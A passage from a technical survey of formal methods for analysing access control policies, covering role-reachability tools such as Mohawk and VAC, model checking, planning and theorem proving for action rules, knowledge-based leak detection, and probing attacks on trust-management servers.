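The number of users can matter as well. If administrative roles never change hands, the analysis needs to follow only the user in question, because the conditions for assigning a role refer only to the roles of the user receiving it. But many organisations let people gain and lose administrative roles. One user may then become an administrator and change another user's roles, so a simple analysis has to track everyone. One university policy that researchers use for testing has 32 roles and 943 users, which gives 2³⁰¹⁷⁶ conceivable states.

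Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato proved in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that tracking k + 1 users is enough, where k is the number of administrative roles. Their proof takes any successful attack and deletes every role change that the attack does not need. Changes to a helper's roles remain only if the attack at some point depends on that helper as the only member of an administrative role. Any changes to the helper's roles after the last such point can also be deleted. Each administrative role then accounts for at most one helper, which leaves at most k helpers and the user who reaches the target.

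### How tools shrink large policies

Jayaraman and colleagues built their tool, Mohawk, on the assumption that most mistakes involve few roles. It starts with the target role and adds other roles in rounds, beginning with those that appear in the conditions for the target. After each round it passes the partial policy to a model checker. In the version with the planted error, the first round contains only BudgetCommittee and the administrative role, so no rule applies. The second adds Finance, but Bob is not in Finance. The third adds Acct and Audit, and the model checker finds the attack without analysing the technical support and IT roles.

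Every partial policy allows only steps that the full policy also allows, so any attack Mohawk finds is real. Proving that no attack exists takes more work, because the tool must include all relevant roles and search long enough sequences. A policy with n roles may need sequences of up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 steps. For the seven roles in the example, this limit is 65 steps, although the true maximum is 4. Mohawk lowers the limit by identifying roles that a user needs to enter or leave at most once.

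By contrast, VAC first tries to prove the policy safe. *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification*, by Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, describes its original method, which turns the policy into a program that counts users. The program counts only users in combinations of roles that appear in the rules, such as "in Acct but not in Audit", and a standard program analyser then estimates the range of each count. If the analyser shows that the count for the target role always stays at zero, the policy is safe, however many new users join. Otherwise, the result may be a false alarm, because the program covers all real sequences of changes but can also include impossible ones. The method proved a bank policy with 136 roles and 2,372 rules safe in about 13 minutes.

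*Vac*, by Ferrara, Madhusudan and colleagues, describes a later version of the tool that combines several methods. It first removes roles, rules and users that cannot affect the answer, then tries the counting method, then searches for a concrete attack, and finally runs a complete analysis if the question is still open. In the first stage, if no condition forbids an administrative role and the role already has a member, the tool can assume that this member stays, because removing them would never make another step possible. If more than k + 1 users have exactly the same roles, it can ignore the surplus.

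Both groups tested policies for a bank with 10 to 40 branches, and generated policies with up to 40,000 roles. The bank wants no employee to hold more than three of the five roles in a division. Jayaraman and colleagues express this with six assignment rules per role, each requiring that the employee lack a different pair of the other four roles.

| Policy | Roles | Rules (approx.) | Mohawk | VAC |
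|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 10 branches | 343 | 2,200 | 48 s | 0.1 s |
| Bank, 20 branches | 683 | 4,400 | 4 min 26 s | 0.1–0.2 s |
| Bank, 30 branches | 1,023 | 6,700 | 14 min 36 s | 0.2–0.4 s |
| Bank, 40 branches | 1,363 | 8,900 | out of memory | 0.2–0.7 s |
| Largest generated policy with "not" and revocation | 40,000 | 200,000 | 2 min 45 s | 1.6 s |

VAC ran on a newer computer with four times as much memory, but this alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. Most of the gain probably comes from the removal step. In the 10-branch bank, the older simplification methods that Jayaraman and colleagues tried left 252 of the 343 roles, while VAC left three.

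These times are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on the hardest policies. In every test in the table the target role was reachable, so the tools had to find an attack rather than prove that none existed. The attacks were also easy to find. To create the error in the bank policy, Jayaraman and colleagues added rules that give out four of the five roles unconditionally. Mohawk needed only two rounds of additions on average. VAC reduced the generated policy from 40,000 roles to four, so the number of roles is a poor measure of difficulty.

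The evidence about proofs of safety is more limited but encouraging. Ferrara and colleagues modified the bank policy to include 2,000 users and removed the error from two versions. VAC proved each version safe in about a quarter of a second. It also proved several hospital and university requirements, all in less than a second.

Newer tools for administrative roles are hard to find. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still presents RBAC-PAT, a tool from 2009, as a representative example. In Mohawk's tests, RBAC-PAT solved the largest policies without "not" in about six minutes but ran out of time on the largest policies with "not". Recent work has turned to other models. For the next-generation access control model, Tan and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that is much faster than brute force under realistic assumptions. However, the algorithm comes close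 to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes, which organisations use to keep incompatible duties apart.

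## Checking action rules by model checking, planning and theorem proving

The administrative rules in the previous section change one person's membership of one role at a time. Action rules can do more, because a fact may link two people and a single request may change many facts. For example, in a university's student information system, lecturers can appoint students as demonstrators for other students, and a demonstrator can set marks. If two students were demonstrators of each other, they could set each other's marks. Zhang, Ryan and Guelev used this system as a case study for their RW framework, and Becker later encoded it in DynPAL, so the same question has answers from three methods.

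A simplified version of the policy needs only two actions:

```
appoint(l, x, y) :- isLecturer(l), higher(x, y), +demOf(x, y)
dismiss(l, x, y) :- isLecturer(l), higher(x, y), −demOf(x, y)
```

`demOf(x, y)` means x is y's demonstrator, and `higher(x, y)` means x is in a higher year than y. Suppose Lena is a lecturer, Pia is a third-year student, Omar is a first-year student, and nobody is a demonstrator yet. A state is bad if it contains both `demOf(Pia, Omar)` and `demOf(Omar, Pia)`.

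### Model checking: covering every state

A model checker needs a finite system. The analyst therefore lists the people and objects involved, and a program replaces each rule with all its instances for them. Koleini and colleagues write the demonstrator requirement for two named students, a2 and a3:

AG ¬(demonstratorOf(a2, a3) ∧ demonstratorOf(a3, a2))

AG means "at every point on every path". For Pia and Omar, only two demonstrator facts matter, so there are four conceivable states. Koleini's PoliVer searches backwards from the states it is asked about. Applied to this example, the search goes as follows:

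1. It begins with the bad state, in which Pia and Omar are each other's demonstrators.
2. It looks for states from which a permitted action leads there. Lena could appoint Pia in a state where Omar is already Pia's demonstrator, so the search adds that state.
3. It looks for states that lead to the one it has just added. Appointing Omar would lead there, but the policy does not permit this because he is in the lower year. Dismissing Pia would also lead there, but only from the bad state itself.
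4. It finds no further states. The starting state is not among the two it has collected, so the bad state is unreachable.

Without the condition `higher(x, y)`, the search would get back to the starting state and return an attack with two appointments.

RW, the older framework, describes each fact by two conditions, one for reading it and one for changing it. The demonstrator rule might look like this, where `user` stands for whoever makes the request:

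```
demOf(x, y) {
   read  : isLecturer(user) ∨ user = x ∨ user = y
   write : isLecturer(user) ∧ higher(x, y)
}
```

As in PoliVer, a query names a coalition and one or more successive goals. An analyst could ask whether Lena, Pia and Omar can make the two students each other's demonstrators. Without Lena, the answer is no whatever the years are, because students cannot appoint anyone.

AcPeg, the model checker for RW, returns a strategy if the coalition can achieve its goal. *Synthesising verified access control systems through model checking* explains that the policy may give legitimate users too few permissions if they cannot achieve a goal, and that if a malicious goal is achievable, the strategy gives clues about which rule to repair. AcPeg can also convert the policy into XACML, a standard language for access control policies, so that developers can build a working system on the converted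 file.

Reading makes the search harder than ordinary reachability. Suppose Lena wants one of two students to be the other's demonstrator but does not know which of them is in the higher year. She has to look this up first, and her strategy needs a suitable appointment for either answer. A strategy thus alternates between "there is an action" and "for every answer", possibly many times. Koleini notes that the usual temporal logics cannot express such alternations of arbitrary length. PoliVer therefore looks for one partial strategy that works if a fact is true and another that works if it is false, and joins them into a conditional strategy. Koleini proves that this search always ends, returns only strategies that reach the goal, and finds a strategy whenever one exists.

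AcPeg also has to record what the coalition has learned. For each fact in the policy there are seven possibilities:

- The coalition knows nothing about the fact (one possibility).
- It has set the fact without reading it first, so it knows only the current value (two possibilities).
- It has read the fact, so it knows both the original value and the current one (four possibilities).

Each additional fact multiplies the number of knowledge states by seven, but only doubles the number of states in an ordinary transition system. Five students have 20 possible demonstrator facts, which gives about a million ordinary states and 8 × 10¹⁶ knowledge states. With a sixth student, there are 30 facts, about a billion ordinary states and 2 × 10²⁵ knowledge states. PoliVer avoids this growth because it considers knowledge only after it has found a strategy.

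RW is also limited to changing a single fact with each write. In Koleini's example, when a reviewer resigns from a conference paper, their sub-reviewers should lose their assignments at the same moment. PoliVer and X-Policy both allow actions with several effects. *Modelling and verifying dynamic access control policies using knowledge-based model checking* (Qunoo, 2012) describes X-Policy.

These research tools have their own search algorithms, but a general-purpose model checker can handle policies that do not need RW's treatment of knowledge. Hu's guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how to convert a policy's transition model into an automaton and compares the available tools.

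### Planning: searching for an attack

If the analyst mainly wants to find an attack, covering every state may be unnecessary. Becker and Nanz wrote a search algorithm for SMP, the predecessor of DynPAL. It works backwards from a description of the target, such as "the customer has watched the film and has not bought it". The description lists facts that must be present and facts that must be absent, so one search step can cover many states. The algorithm returns the shortest useful sequences of requests. In the film shop example, it confirmed that no sequence lets a customer watch without buying. However, it handles only policies without variables.

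For DynPAL, Becker used existing planners instead of writing another search algorithm. Researchers have improved planners for decades, partly through a competition held every two years since 1998, and most of them accept a common input language, PDDL. A PDDL problem has two parts. One describes the available operators, each with a precondition and effects. The other lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. For the demonstrator question, these are:

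- **Operators:** `appoint` and `dismiss`
- **Objects:** Lena, Pia and Omar
- **Starting facts:** `isLecturer(Lena)` and `higher(Pia, Omar)`
- **Goal:** two different students x and y with `demOf(x, y)` and `demOf(y, x)`

No plan exists for this problem. But if a clerk had also entered `higher(Omar, Pia)` by mistake, the planner could return `appoint(Lena, Pia, Omar)` followed by `appoint(Lena, Omar, Pia)`.

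The two demonstrator rules translate into PDDL almost word for word. Most of the work in Becker's translation concerns DynPAL features that PDDL lacks.

A PDDL operator can refer only to stored facts. The translation therefore replaces each derived condition with its definition, and each call to another action with that action's body, until only stored facts remain. The method excludes recursive definitions, such as the one for a whole chain of appointments, because replacing them would never end.

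**Conditions after an update.** DynPAL can check a condition halfway through an action, while PDDL evaluates everything in the state before the action. The translation therefore calculates what must be true beforehand for the later condition to succeed. After an update `+{p(x) : g(x)}`, the fact p(t) holds if p(t) held before or g(t) did. After `−{p(x) : g(x)}`, it holds if p(t) held before and g(t) did not. Suppose an action makes x a manager and then requires every manager to be a registered user:

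```
promote(x) :- +isMgr(x), ¬∃z (isMgr(z), ¬isUser(z))
```

After the update, z is a manager if z was one before or z is x. The equivalent precondition is

¬∃z ((isMgr(z) ∨ z = x) ∧ ¬isUser(z))

which means that x and all existing managers must already be registered users.

In DynPAL, an action that removes a fact and then inserts it leaves the fact in place. PDDL, as Becker describes it, applies all insertions before any removals, so the same action would delete the fact. The translation from DynPAL to PDDL avoids this by not removing any fact that the action later inserts.

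The result is one PDDL operator for each DynPAL action. To check whether someone could ever carry out a particular action, an analyst can also use that action's translated precondition as the goal. Coalitions have no direct counterpart in Becker's queries, although he suggests that it may be possible to transform the policy first to handle them. For a simple coalition, the analyst could add a condition to every action requiring the requester to be a member.

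### Theorem proving: showing that every action preserves a property

Unlike the previous two methods, Becker's other method does not need a list of everyone involved. It tests whether a property φ is an invariant, meaning that if φ holds in a state, it still holds after any permitted action. If φ also holds at the start, it holds in every reachable state, by induction on the number of actions taken. The proof needs only one step for each type of action, however many actions people later take.

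For each action a with parameters x̄, the theorem prover has to establish this formula for all values of the parameters:

φ₀ ∧ exec(a(x̄)) ∧ names ⇒ φₙ

- φ₀ is the property before the action, and φₙ is the property after its n updates.
- exec(a(x̄)) describes a successful execution: its conditions hold, each update has its effect, and all other facts stay the same.
- "names" states that different names in the policy stand for different things.

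The formula has to be true in every finite structure, which means for every finite number of people and objects. For `appoint`, which makes one update, the middle part is:

```
isLecturer₀(l) ∧ higher₀(x, y)
∧ ∀u,v: demOf₁(u, v) ↔ demOf₀(u, v) ∨ (u = x ∧ v = y)
∧ all other facts are the same at times 0 and 1
```

Taking φ to be "no two students are demonstrators of each other" does not give an invariant, although it is the obvious choice. φ holds in a state where Omar is Pia's demonstrator although Pia is in the higher year, but Lena can then appoint Pia as Omar's demonstrator, which makes φ false. The first state is unreachable from the normal start, because nobody could have appointed Omar as Pia's demonstrator. The proof still fails because it considers every state in which φ holds. PoliVer's backward search would encounter the same state in step 2 and discard it in step 3.

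The remedy is to prove a stronger property that excludes such states:

- Every demonstrator is in a higher year than the student they are appointed for.
- No two different students are each in a higher year than the other.

Appointing someone preserves the first condition, because `appoint` requires it for the new pair. Dismissing someone also preserves it, because this only removes a fact that the condition restricts. Neither action changes the years, so the second condition still holds. Together the two conditions rule out mutual demonstrators, for any number of students. Becker's invariant for the full policy also had to include the condition that the "higher year" relation never holds in both directions.

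A failed proof can also reveal a real fault. Suppose the registrar may record that a student has overtaken another:

```
overtake(r, x, y) :- isRegistrar(r), higher(x, y),
                     −higher(x, y), +higher(y, x)
```

Pia becomes Omar's demonstrator, then takes three years off and falls behind him. Her appointment violates the first condition, so the proof for `overtake` fails. This time the bad state is reachable, because Lena can also appoint Omar as Pia's demonstrator. Adding `−demOf(x, y)` to `overtake` solves the problem, because the change of year then also ends the old appointment.

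Becker runs Prover9 to search for a proof of the formula and, in parallel, Mace4 to search for a finite counterexample. A proof confirms that φ is an invariant, and a counterexample shows that it is not. Neither program can succeed on formulas that are true in all finite structures but false in an infinite one. A more common difficulty is finding the right invariant. Becker leaves automatic help with this to future work, so the analyst has to study each counterexample, decide whether the state is reachable, and either strengthen the property or repair the policy.

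### How long the methods took

Becker encoded three of Zhang, Ryan and Guelev's case studies and compared his running times with those they reported for AcPeg. "Constants" are the people and objects in the finite model.

| Question | Constants | AcPeg | Becker's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a conference chair make someone a reviewer? | 7 | 3,600 ms | 120 ms (planner) |
| Can someone read a review of a paper before submitting her own? | 4 | 250 ms | 125 ms (planner) |
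| Can two managers set each other's bonuses? | 6 | 288 ms | 120 ms (planner) |
| The same | 12 | 22,500 ms | 120 ms (planner) |
| The same | 18 | 177,357 ms | 120 ms (planner) |
| Can two students be each other's demonstrators? | 10 | 33,807 ms | planner did not finish; 1,114 ms (invariant) |

The answer is no only for the demonstrator question. The planner, FF, failed to establish this within a reasonable time. The invariant took 234 ms to translate into a formula and 880 ms to prove.

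Becker warns against comparing the times directly, because the tools solve different problems. AcPeg counts a goal as reached only if the coalition knows it has reached it. This requires reading facts, and because each reading may return true or false, AcPeg's task is probably harder. AcPeg's own times can still be compared with each other, and tripling the number of constants in the bonus question increased its time more than 600-fold.

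The planner's constant 120 ms is weak evidence that it searches quickly, because most of the plans had three steps or fewer, and nearly identical times for different policies suggest that starting the programs took longer than searching. To get a longer plan, Becker reran the question about reading reviews from a state that contained only a conference chair, and the planner found an eight-step plan in 140 ms. This is still a short attack on a small policy, but it supports his explanation that a planner can search towards the goal, while a model checker has more work to do for every additional person in the model. Planners are good at finding attacks, but model checkers are better at showing that a finite system has none.

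The theorem prover also proved an invariant of a conference policy, that anyone who reviews or sub-reviews a paper, or has submitted a review of it, is not one of its authors. The proof holds for any number of papers and people. Generating the formula took 990 ms and proving it took 3,200 ms.

### How hard the problem is in general

Planning research also provides the complexity of the reachability question for DynPAL. Becker derives these results for policies that his translation can handle and for goals that require certain facts to be present:

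| Restrictions | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| Unlimited supply of constants | semi-decidable |
| Finite list of constants | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Finite list, fixed policy, preconditions joined only by "and" | in PSPACE |
| The same, with no negated conditions and no removals | polynomial |
| The same, with at most one condition per action | in NLOGSPACE |

"Semi-decidable" means that a program can find any attack that exists by trying longer sequences with more people, but no program can always tell when there is no attack. With a finite list of constants, an exhaustive search always ends, but it may need exponential memory, because a relation with k arguments has nᵏ possible facts for n constants, and k may be large. If the policy is fixed, k is fixed too, so a state takes only polynomial memory.

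If a policy has no negated conditions or removals, a program can carry out every permitted action until nothing new appears, as with role rules that don't use "not". The simplified demonstrator policy nearly has this form. None of its conditions requires a fact to be absent, so dismissing someone never helps an attacker, and the analyst can leave out `dismiss`. The last class in the table, NLOGSPACE, contains problems that need very little memory. Finding an attack is in this class when each action depends on a single fact, because the program only has to follow a path from one fact to the next.

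### What a "no" means

The three methods can all fail to find an attack on the same policy, but this supports a different conclusion in each case.

| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AcPeg finds no strategy | The coalition cannot knowingly reach the goal in this finite model | Other people, other starting facts, and reaching the goal unknowingly |
| The planner completes its search without a plan | No sequence reaches the goal from this start with these constants | Other people and other starting facts |
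| The planner runs out of time | Nothing | Everything |
| The prover confirms the invariant | No sequence breaks it, for any number of people, from any start where it holds | Whether it holds at the actual start |
| The prover refutes the invariant | Some action can break it from some state | Whether that state is reachable |

A "no" from AcPeg is a weaker safety result because AcPeg requires the coalition to know that it has reached its goal. Suppose Pia is already Omar's demonstrator, but the coalition may not read this fact. If the coalition could make Omar her demonstrator too, the university would have a problem even though the coalition could not tell that it had succeeded. A "no" from a plain reachability check, as in Becker's planning method, rules out this case.

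A result for five people may not hold for six. Suppose the university lets a lecturer ignore the year rule if three other lecturers have signed a waiver. Making two students each other's demonstrators now takes four lecturers and two students. If nobody is both a lecturer and a student, checking every possible group of five people finds no attack, but checking a group of four lecturers and two students finds one. Running the model checker for two, three, four and five people without finding an attack is therefore encouraging, but does not prove that the policy is safe for larger groups.

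For administrative role rules and RT policies, there is a provable limit on the number of people beyond which adding more does not change the answer. Action rules have no such general limit, because it would make reachability decidable for an unlimited number of people, and that problem is undecidable.

Becker therefore recommends combining planning with theorem proving. If the planner finds no attack, the theorem prover may be able to show that none exists for any number of people. If the prover refutes the invariant, the planner can search for a real sequence of actions that violates it. A model checker is useful when the planner does not finish and nobody can find a suitable invariant, if a result for a fixed group of people is enough.

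### Agents who join and leave

In an open system, agents can join and leave while the system is running. An invariant proof can cover this if it includes joining and leaving among the actions. But invariants cannot express requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) extends model checking to open systems and to requirements of this kind, as well as those about what agents know.

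In their model all agents follow the same template, although a finite number of different templates would also work. At any moment a new agent may join in its initial state, or an existing agent may leave for good. Each run involves a finite number of agents, but there is no upper limit on that number.

Verification is still undecidable in general. The proof represents a counter's value by the number of agents in a state assigned to that counter, so seven agents in that state represent the value seven. The environment raises the counter by recruiting another agent, and the counter drops whenever one of its agents leaves. The system can therefore simulate a machine whose counters may lose value at any time, and no algorithm can decide whether every run of such a machine halts.

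Kouvaros and colleagues identify one class of open systems for which the problem is decidable. In these "collective" systems, an agent's next state may depend on which actions took place but not on which or how many agents performed them. The method gives every agent two extra states, "not yet joined" and "left", and actions for joining and leaving. The open system then satisfies a requirement exactly when the modified system satisfies it for every fixed number of agents, which an existing algorithm can check.

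When agents mostly act one at a time, verification remains undecidable, and the method may end without an answer. The method searches for a cutoff, a number of agents c such that a requirement holds for c agents if and only if it holds for every larger number. If a cutoff exists and newcomers can enter only at certain points in the protocol, checking systems with up to c agents is enough.

Kouvaros and colleagues implemented both methods in a tool called MCMAS-OP. One test modelled robots stopping in a target area on a track. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build, and all three requirements held for any number of robots. The other test modelled trains sharing a tunnel, with a controller that admits one at a time. This model had 45 reachable states. The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, but refuted the requirement that a red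 light always turns green again. If a train leaves the system while in the tunnel, for example by losing its connection, the light stays red for ever.

An authorisation policy can have the same fault if it gives someone an exclusive right that only they can release. The cheque policy avoids it, because any manager may cancel or authorise a payment that an absent colleague initiated.

Neither test involves an access control policy, and the decidable class does not fit the demonstrator question well. Whether Lena may appoint Omar depends on who he is and whose demonstrator he would become, but agents in a collective system respond only to the kinds of action that occur. A student's state would also have to record each of their demonstrators by name, and the number of possible names is unlimited. An invariant is still the most direct way to get a result that holds for any number of people when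 the rules relate particular people.

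## Checking what agents can infer from what they may see

A policy can keep a fact unreadable and still give it away, because people can work it out from other facts they may read. Koleini and colleagues give the example of a conference whose committee members both submit and review papers. Two rules control what each member sees:

- how many papers every reviewer has
- which papers every reviewer has, except those the member wrote

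The exception should keep authors from learning who reviews their work. Suppose Alice wrote paper 1, and Bob and Carl share five papers between them:

| Reviewer | Actual papers | Number Alice sees | Papers Alice sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 2, 4 |
| Carl | 3, 5 | 2 | 3, 5 |

Bob is reviewing three papers, but Alice can see only two of them. The third must be one she wrote, and she wrote only paper 1, so Bob is her reviewer. If she could see only how many papers each reviewer has, or only the lists of papers, she would have to guess between Bob and Carl.

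### What it means to know a fact

To find such leaks, a program needs a definition of knowledge that includes reasoning. Interpreted systems provide one, based on each agent's local state. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent:

Kₐ φ holds in state s if and only if φ holds in every reachable state s′ with lₐ(s′) = lₐ(s).

Here Kₐ φ means "agent a knows that φ", and lₐ(s) is a's local state when the whole system is in state s.

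To test whether Alice knows her reviewer, the program looks for a reachable state with the same numbers and lists in which Bob does not review paper 1. No such state exists, because Bob would then have only papers 2 and 4 and Alice would see the number 2 instead of 3, so Alice knows that Bob reviews her paper. If the conference stopped showing the numbers, a state in which Carl has paper 1 would look the same to her, and she would no longer know who her reviewer is.

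The requirement that an author a of paper p never learns that b reviews it is:

AG (allAssigned ∧ reviewer(p, b) → ¬Kₐ reviewer(p, b))

- AG means "at every point on every path".
- `allAssigned` means that every paper has its reviewers.
- `reviewer(p, b)` means that b reviews p.
- The arrow means "if … then", and ¬Kₐ means "a does not know that".

The formula allows Alice to learn who is not her reviewer, and in the table she does know that Carl is not. It also covers only certainty, so if Bob were her reviewer in 99 of 100 states that look the same to her, she would still not "know" it. However, the definition is strict in assuming that agents know the policy and draw every conclusion that follows. An analysis may therefore report a leak that few authors would notice, which is reasonable when the aim is secrecy.

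Some requirements specify what an agent must know, rather than what it must not know. In the conference system EasyChair, chairs can edit a member's profile, and the member should be able to find out. Koleini writes this requirement as AG (profileUpdated(a) → Kₐ profileUpdated(a)). The 2011 thesis lists the failure to meet it as a weakness of EasyChair, but does not include a model of the real system.

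### From read permissions to local states

The model comes from a policy with action rules and read rules, which determine who may see which facts. For the conference, two of the rules might be:

```
assign(c, b, p)         :- chair(c), ¬author(p, b), +reviewer(p, b)
read(a, reviewer(p, b)) :- member(a), ¬author(p, a)
```

As before, each agent's local state has a read mark and a copy of the value for every fact. To keep these correct, the method of Koleini and colleagues splits each action into versions. Suppose the chair assigns Bob to paper 1. If an agent may read this fact after the action, one version sets the agent's mark and updates its copy. If not, another version clears the mark and leaves the copy unchanged. Dan, a committee member who did not write the paper, may read the fact, but Alice may not.

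An action that changes only the permission needs three versions. If Dan joins the committee, for instance, there is one version where he can now read the fact and it is true, one where he can read it and it is false, and one where he still lacks permission.

The number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents, an action that changes one fact can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Koleini calls this growth a big limitation of the approach.

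In this model, agents always know the facts they may currently read, but they can know others too. AcPeg and PoliVer miss the leak because they treat a fact as known only if someone in the coalition has read it or set it. Alice never gets permission to read who reviews paper 1, so both tools wrongly report that she cannot find out.

The interpreted system can also miss leaks, because each new value overwrites the old one. Suppose Bob's number rises from 2 to 3 just as the status of paper 1 changes to "assigned". An attentive author would infer that paper 1 was assigned to Bob, but the model does not keep the earlier number unless the analyst adds facts to store it.

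### Hiding facts to make the check feasible

The extra entries make the full model slow to check. Koleini and colleagues therefore start with a much smaller model and add detail only where it matters:

1. The program keeps the facts that occur in the requirement and hides the rest. States that differ only in hidden facts become one state. An action is possible in the smaller model if some values of the hidden facts would permit it.
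2. A model checker examines the smaller model. If the requirement holds there, it also holds in the full model, because every real sequence of steps has a counterpart in the smaller one.
3. If the model checker returns a counterexample, the program replays it in the full model. If the replay succeeds, the flaw is real.
4. If the replay gets stuck, the program identifies hidden facts that blocked it, makes them visible and returns to step 2.

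The loop always ends, since in the worst case it arrives at the full model.

Koleini works through the loop for the student demonstrators from the previous section. In this version of the policy, x can become y's demonstrator only if x is in a higher year than y and y is not in a higher year than x. The first model keeps only two facts: whether Pia is Omar's demonstrator, and whether Omar is Pia's. Because the model hides the students' years, both appointments look possible, and the model checker returns them as an attack. The replay fails at Omar's appointment because he is not in a higher year than Pia. The program then makes `higher(Omar, Pia)` visible. Pia's appointment now requires this fact to be false, while Omar's requires it to be true. No action changes the fact, so the requirement holds. A single round of refinement was enough even with ten people.

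Requirements about knowledge complicate the replay. To refute "agent a knows φ", the model checker needs a second state that looks the same to agent a but in which φ is false, and a path showing that this state is reachable. The counterexample is therefore a tree instead of a single sequence. The program has to find real states that fit all the branches at once. Each state of the smaller model stands for many real ones, so branches that can each be replayed separately may require different real states.

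The leak requirement raises a further problem because Alice must *not* know something. Hiding facts makes more states look alike, so agents in the smaller model may appear to know less than they do. With Bob's number hidden, Alice appears not to know her reviewer, and step 2 would wrongly declare the policy safe. For such requirements, the program does not accept "holds" as an answer while parts of her local state are hidden. Instead, it prompts the analyst to choose which of them to make visible, then checks again, until it finds a real counterexample or her whole local state is visible.

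### Flaws and running times

The case studies covered the conference and an employee information system as well as the student demonstrators:

| Requirement | Result | Rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| An author never becomes a reviewer of their own paper | holds | 1 |
| Nobody submits a review after reading someone else's review of the same paper | fails | 5 |
| If the company has no director, nobody can give a manager a bonus | fails | 1 |
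| An author never knows who reviews their paper | fails | 7 |
| Once all papers have reviewers, an author always knows who reviews their paper | holds | 12 |

The second requirement fails because a committee member can read a colleague's review of a paper before the chair assigns the member that paper, and then submit a review. In the company, a manager resigns and another manager sets the bonus. The "holds" in the last row is a bad result for the conference because the leak does not depend on an unlucky distribution of papers.

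The last two checks each took about 110 minutes on the full model. Refinement cut the first to 148 seconds and the second to 174 seconds. In *Model Checking Agent Knowledge in Dynamic Access Control Policies*, Koleini, Ritter and Ryan explain that an analyst guided the refinement for the first check, while the program did it alone for the second. The 148-second result therefore depends partly on the analyst making good choices.

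For a conference with three people and two papers, the full model has 71 true-or-false variables and so 2⁷¹ (about 2 × 10²¹) conceivable states. Koleini's final model for the leak had 28 variables and about 270 million conceivable states, and the one for the last requirement had 19 and about 520,000.

These are tiny conferences, and Koleini deliberately added the two leaking rules to the policy. The results show that the method can find a known leak, but there is no evidence yet that it would find an unexpected one in a system the size of EasyChair. Koleini recommends using it alongside faster tools such as PoliVer, which can check most other requirements.

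The conference could close this leak by leaving Alice's own papers out of the numbers she sees. She would then see the number 2 next to Bob's two visible papers. Dan may read the assignment, so he could still tell her who her reviewer is. The model would cover this only if the analyst included telling someone as an action.

### Learning about a policy from its answers

An outsider who may read nothing can still learn from a server's yes-or-no answers. Many servers combine their own policy with credentials that the requester submits, so the requester can change the credentials and see whether the answer changes. This is a probing attack. Becker, Russo and Sultana, in *Foundations of Logic-Based Trust Management*, published in 2012, describe one against a service with this public rule:

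```
service.canRegister(x) :- x.hasConsented(service)
```

As in RT, the name before the dot shows who makes the statement, so anyone may register after stating that they consent to the service's terms. Eve wants to find out whether Bob is registered, which is confidential. She issues two credentials in her own name:

```
c1:  eve.hasConsented(service) :- eve.isRegistered(bob)
c2:  eve.isRegistered(bob)     :- service.isRegistered(bob)
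```

With c1, Eve consents on condition that she states that Bob is registered. With c2, she accepts the service's statement on whether he is. She first submits c1 alone with a request to register, and the service refuses. From this she learns that the policy does not already contain her consent or a statement by her about Bob. She then submits both credentials. If the service now accepts, Bob is registered, and if it still refuses, he is not.

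Neither credential looks suspicious, because conditions and delegation are normal features of these policy languages. Becker and colleagues point out that a service generally cannot prevent such attacks by filtering credentials without severely restricting the policy's intended use.

A fact is called detectable if it holds in every policy that would have given the agent the same answers, and opaque otherwise. Koleini notes that this resembles the definition of knowledge, with policies in place of states and the answers in place of the local state.

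The logic that Becker and colleagues developed has an operator for submitting credentials. □{c} φ means "if someone submitted c, φ would hold". If q stands for "Eve may register", the successful attack becomes:

□{eve.hasConsented(service)} q ∧ ¬□{c1} q ∧ □{c1, c2} q → service.isRegistered(bob)

The first part of the formula expresses what Eve knows from the public rule, and the next two parts give the answers. Bob's registration is detectable if the formula holds for every possible policy.

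An ordinary "if … then" could not replace the □. In classical logic, "if Bob is registered, Eve may register" is true whenever Bob is not registered. But a credential stating that Bob is registered would not necessarily get Eve in. The logic therefore treats submission as a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the policy were different. One law of the logic expresses the core of Eve's reasoning, for any φ that does not itself contain □:

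□{p :- r} φ ↔ φ ∨ (r ∧ ¬p ∧ □{p} φ)

φ is true after adding the credential "p if r" only if either φ was already true, or r already holds, p does not, and adding p would make φ true. So if adding c2 turns a refusal into a yes, c2's condition must hold.

Becker and colleagues prove that their nine axioms and three proof rules derive exactly the formulas that hold for all Datalog policies. The result therefore applies to RT, but not to the 1993 calculus of Abadi and colleagues, where "says" is an operator in its own right. To check a formula automatically, a program translates it into one that uses only "and", "or" and "not", then passes the translated formula to a standard solver. The translated formula can be exponentially longer than the original.

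### How many probes the analysis can handle

In the benchmark, a cluster of computers runs a job if the user is a member and owns the job, and if the cluster may read the job's data. Eve has four credentials. Two are from a certificate authority and state that she is a member and that she owns the job. The other two are her own permissions for the cluster to read the data, one unconditional and one that applies only if Bob is a member. She can submit any of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With the certificate authority's two credentials, the job runs if she adds the unconditional permission but not if she adds only the conditional one, so Eve learns that Bob is not a member.

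Becker and colleagues compared their program with an older one by Koleini and Becker. The older program searches for a policy that gives the same answers but in which the secret is false.

| Test | Probes | Older program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is not a member | 16 | 28 ms | 10 ms |
| Bob is a member | 16 | 28 ms | 10 ms |
| First test plus 3 irrelevant credentials | 128 | 218 ms | 44 ms |
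| First test, but the query also requires that Eve is not banned | 16 | 3,954 ms | 119 ms |
| The same, with only the necessary probes | 3 | 16 ms | 13 ms |
| First test plus 10 irrelevant credentials | 16,384 | 408 s | 7 s |
| First test plus 14 irrelevant credentials | 262,144 | out of memory | 179 s |

The new program makes larger cases feasible, but the number of probes still doubles with each additional credential. Choosing the relevant probes by hand also helps, as the three-probe test shows, but the analyst has to know which ones matter.

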